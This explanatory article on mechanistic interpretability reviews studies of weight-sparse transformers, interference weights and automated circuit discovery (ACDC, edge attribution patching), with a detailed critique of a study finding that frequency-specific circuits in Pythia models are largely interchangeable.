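Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in MLP blocks. They removed a weight, had a language model write a rule for when it matters, and checked the rule on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 percent. About 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero weights passed reliably in two sparse models, compared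 with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser models of a given size were less capable. They have also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones. As an alternative, they have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps that translate between the two at each layer.

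The small circuits may also misrepresent the sparse models. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with simple stories and found circuits that did things the full model doesn't do. One set of prompts required a pronoun that matched a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units with over 95 percent accuracy on this nonsense task, compared with about 10 units for the real task.

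In another case, a head attended to the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token. Some units also changed their function. The clearest failure came from prompts with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name. Many of the circuits chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of these same-gender prompts.

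The search can cause this because it chooses which units to remove by how well the remaining ones do the task, so it can remove units whose effects happen to cancel, or leave a residual stream with a smaller norm, which the final normalization amplifies. When Drori froze the normalization factors, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing made them generalize better in one model but worse in another, so normalization isn't the whole explanation. Drori set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori's conclusion that the search method is flawed, not sparse training itself, seems fair. One reply to the post suggests a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which discarded units to switch back on.

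### Real connections that serve no function

Removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" lowers the "utions" logit, so the weight passes the test for a direct interaction. But it only makes the model's predictions worse. Ablating a component and measuring the change in its target can therefore show whether a connection is real, but not whether it is functional. Testing whether it is functional requires a measure of how well the model performs, such as the loss.

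Interference weights resemble the ghost interactions in brain recordings, which are copies of real interactions between other sources, created by signal leakage. The equation for $V_{ij}$ has the same form as that for the cross-spectrum of mixed sources. In both, a real connection produces weaker copies between whatever overlaps with its two ends, and a copy looks much like any other connection.

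Despite the likeness, only an interference weight affects the system being studied. A ghost exists only in the analyst's estimate of brain activity, so better recordings would remove it without changing how the brain works. An interference weight remains even when the analyst has measured everything perfectly, because the model itself computes with the overlapping directions. Activating the source of an interference weight therefore changes its target, whereas stimulating one end of a ghost would not affect the other.

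Whether a connection is functional also depends on the text. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average effect could change on different data. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, someone looking for such inputs would want to know about the connections that someone analysing the model's normal behaviour would discard.

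## Circuits that differ by word frequency but compute the same thing

Measuring the loss shows whether a connection helps the model on ordinary text. To explain a single behaviour, researchers need to know which connections the model uses for that task, and algorithms now search for them automatically. But the same algorithm can return different circuits for the same model and task. Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences mean the model computes something different.

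### What an edge is

An edge is one earlier component's term in the sum that a later component reads. To cut it, the experimenter replaces that term with its value on a corrupted prompt, for one reader only. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input of component $v$ as

$$\sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of earlier component $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise.

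The test for a direct interaction makes the same change but measures the output of $v$, whereas circuit discovery measures the output of the whole model. Common input alone can't produce a positive result in either test, but circuit discovery also leaves out real interactions that don't affect the task.

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if each head has separate query, key and value inputs. By a new count, 31,320 of them lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

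### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each component, it cuts the incoming edges one by one and measures how much each cut increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, the edge stays cut. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. For prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which should be completed with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges in GPT-2 Small, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

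The order in which ACDC removes edges can change the circuit it finds. Suppose edges $a$ and $b$ each deliver a signal that the task needs, and either one is enough. If ACDC tries removing $a$ first, performance doesn't change, so it discards $a$. Removing $b$ would then ruin performance, so $b$ stays. In the opposite order, only $a$ stays. The two circuits share no edges, although the model is the same.

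Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found this kind of dependence in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

ACDC is slow because each edge needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge is

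$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. This assumes that the loss changes along a straight line as the edge's value changes. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores explained only 27 percent of the variation in the measured effects.

The approximation fails badly where the model's response is flat. Suppose an edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the response equals the edge's value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Cutting the edge lowers the response from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five evenly spaced points, the score in this example has size 0.6, and more points bring it closer to 1.

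Both methods score each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not form connected paths. Makou and colleagues chose ACDC for this reason. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG recovered 2 to 15 percent of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99 percent.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

The task in their study requires only copying. The model reads five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five with random tokens, so there is no pattern to continue.

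Makou and colleagues sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of the Pythia models. Each band contains 703 lowercase words, with word lengths matched across bands. Each sequence uses tokens from one band, except in a control condition that draws from all four in proportion to their frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, with new sequences each time, in five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models predicted at least 92.9 percent of targets correctly in every band, so rare words were not much harder for them. The smallest model predicted only 30 to 67 percent correctly.

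At first, the 75 circuits seemed to specialize by frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2 percent of all edges, compared with 2.5 percent for the most common band. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were 71.7 percent accurate on the rarer ones. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands.

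In the following table, overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The strict core contains only the edges found in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions | Share of circuit accuracy kept by strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
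| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

Changing the band altered the edges only slightly more than repeating the search on the same band did. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs for a band. Yet circuits performed about equally well on another run's test data, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

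Gradient methods have a similar problem. EAP-IG can find quite different circuits in new samples of the same data, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a more stable alternative. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that an edge's importance varies between inputs, even with exact measurement. Small fluctuations in the average over a limited sample can therefore change which edges pass the cutoff.

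### Testing whether the differences matter

Hanna and colleagues had already argued that comparing circuits' edges cannot replace testing how the circuits behave. The accuracies in the table support this, because circuits that share fewer than half their edges do almost equally well on each other's data. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". In the four larger models, a looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99 percent of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit.

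They also tested whether the edges outside the strict core serve only one band. Adding one band's edges to the core raised accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on that band. They define the added edges as those found in only one condition, but the results don't fit that definition. In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet the study reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including many that other bands share. If so, it shows that whole circuits transfer between bands, not that the edges unique to one band do.

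The drop from common to rare words in Pythia-1.4b is the strongest evidence against full equivalence. Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. This explanation would fit a single copying mechanism that needs more edges on rare words, but it also means the smaller circuits leave out something useful.

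A separate experiment replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a sequence in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94 percent of the time. But the replacement worked best at a late layer, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then the stream probably already contains the answer, so the result shows that the model stores the answer in a compatible form for all bands, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

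### Why keeping a whole component inflates the score

Edge-level evaluation of a circuit keeps only the selected edges and corrupts all others, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For the strict core of Pythia-1.4b, accuracy is about 12 percent at edge level and 85 percentage points higher at source level. This inflation is smallest in Pythia-70m, at 22 points.

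The shared vector makes this mistake easy because an ordinary run never calculates the edges separately. Leaving a component's output unchanged therefore preserves all its edges. By a new count, a head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4b has 392 outgoing edges. If a circuit includes just one of them, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 391. The circuit can then seem to explain a behaviour that depends on edges it leaves out.

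Source-level scores are not always higher than edge-level scores, though. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the published indirect-object circuit by ablating edges instead of whole components, and the circuit recovered a larger share of the logit difference. At edge level, with token positions specified, the median was well over 100 percent. Extra connections can hurt performance, so source-level accuracy is not a reliable upper bound. The paper recommends ablating edges whenever the claim is about edges.

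### Two real rules, a second task and small effects

The copying result is informative only if the method can also detect circuits that aren't interchangeable. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or give one from a memorized table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads harmed only the copying, and ablating MLP blocks harmed only the memorized answers.

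In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two variants of the same copying mechanism would be harder to tell apart.

A smaller study used subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. It compared three frequency bands matched for word length. The edges outside the common core again transferred well, keeping 94 to 99 percent of their benefit. In four of the five models, transfer was better from common to rare words than the reverse. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so that pattern may be specific to the copying task.

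The copying study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and it found one of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues consider this a side effect of resampling because it vanished under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the circuits in the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was little left to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. Word frequency may therefore still have a small effect on the mechanism.

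ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together. If two frequency bands use an edge at different positions, a circuit transferred between them preserves both uses. The edge counts imply that the study also combined each head's query, key and value inputs, so its results don't show whether a band uses a connection to direct attention or to supply content.

### How different can two circuits be?

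Chen and colleagues searched directly for alternative circuits. After finding one circuit for the indirect-object task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, whereas random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

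After 20 searches, 11 edges still appeared in every circuit, which chance can't explain. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90 percent accuracy, so this study also found a very small common core.

Three of these edges were enough for 86.7 percent accuracy. They run from the embedding to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This is surprising because 10.7 is a negative name mover. The circuit probably works by counting names. Zero ablation removes all information about the text from the head's queries and keys, so the head spreads its attention evenly. It suppresses each name in proportion to how often it appears, and "John" appears twice. The full model normally uses the head differently, so a circuit can solve a task in a way that the model does not.

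Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 percent. The second result is hard to explain because once 10.7 has lost its direct path to the output, cutting its input can affect accuracy only through the few components after it. Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges when they searched separately for each order of the names.

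They conclude that several mechanisms are already active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which are supposed to take over after damage. Makou and colleagues are more cautious. Their results directly support an unstable search and the existence of several adequate subgraphs, but are only consistent with the model having several independent pathways. The cautious reading seems better, because a circuit that works after thousands of other edges are removed may work differently when those edges are present.

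### When a head is the wrong unit

Even a stable set of edges depends on treating each head as one unit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies transformers trained on sequences from several independent hidden processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that such models can store information about each process in its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. One might expect each process to have its own heads too.

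The task determines only the total that all heads add to each part of the stream. Suppose the model has to add 0.6 of one token's content and 0.4 of another's. One head can supply the 0.6 and a second head the 0.4, or both heads can divide their attention 60 to 40 and each supply half of the total. The sum is the same, but cutting one head's edge removes one token's content in the first case and half of each token's content in the second. The conference paper found that heads may specialize in one process, work together on one, or contribute to several.

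These models are synthetic, and the evidence from language models is weaker. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer into learned parts, most of which have nonzero weights in every head. It treats this as weak evidence that the computation extends across heads.

If a head serves several purposes, an edge between two heads can carry several unrelated signals. Two circuits may then share an edge but use it to carry different signals, just as head 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. Makou and colleagues did not test whether features within a component specialize, so their transfer results can't rule out such specialization.

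### What a discovered edge establishes

An edge in a circuit is evidence of a causal contribution under particular conditions, including the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny model that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge is included in the circuit. Resampling from another prompt leaves the positions unchanged, so the edge appears unnecessary.

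The contribution also depends on which other edges ACDC has already cut. In the example with edges $a$ and $b$, the edge ACDC keeps is essential to the circuit, but removing it from the full model has no effect. Showing that an edge is necessary in the full model requires cutting only that edge.

Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repetition filters out edges that depend on the sample, but it doesn't prove that the remaining edges are irreplaceable. If ACDC always tries removing $a$ before $b$, it will keep $b$ every time, even though $a$ would work just as well.
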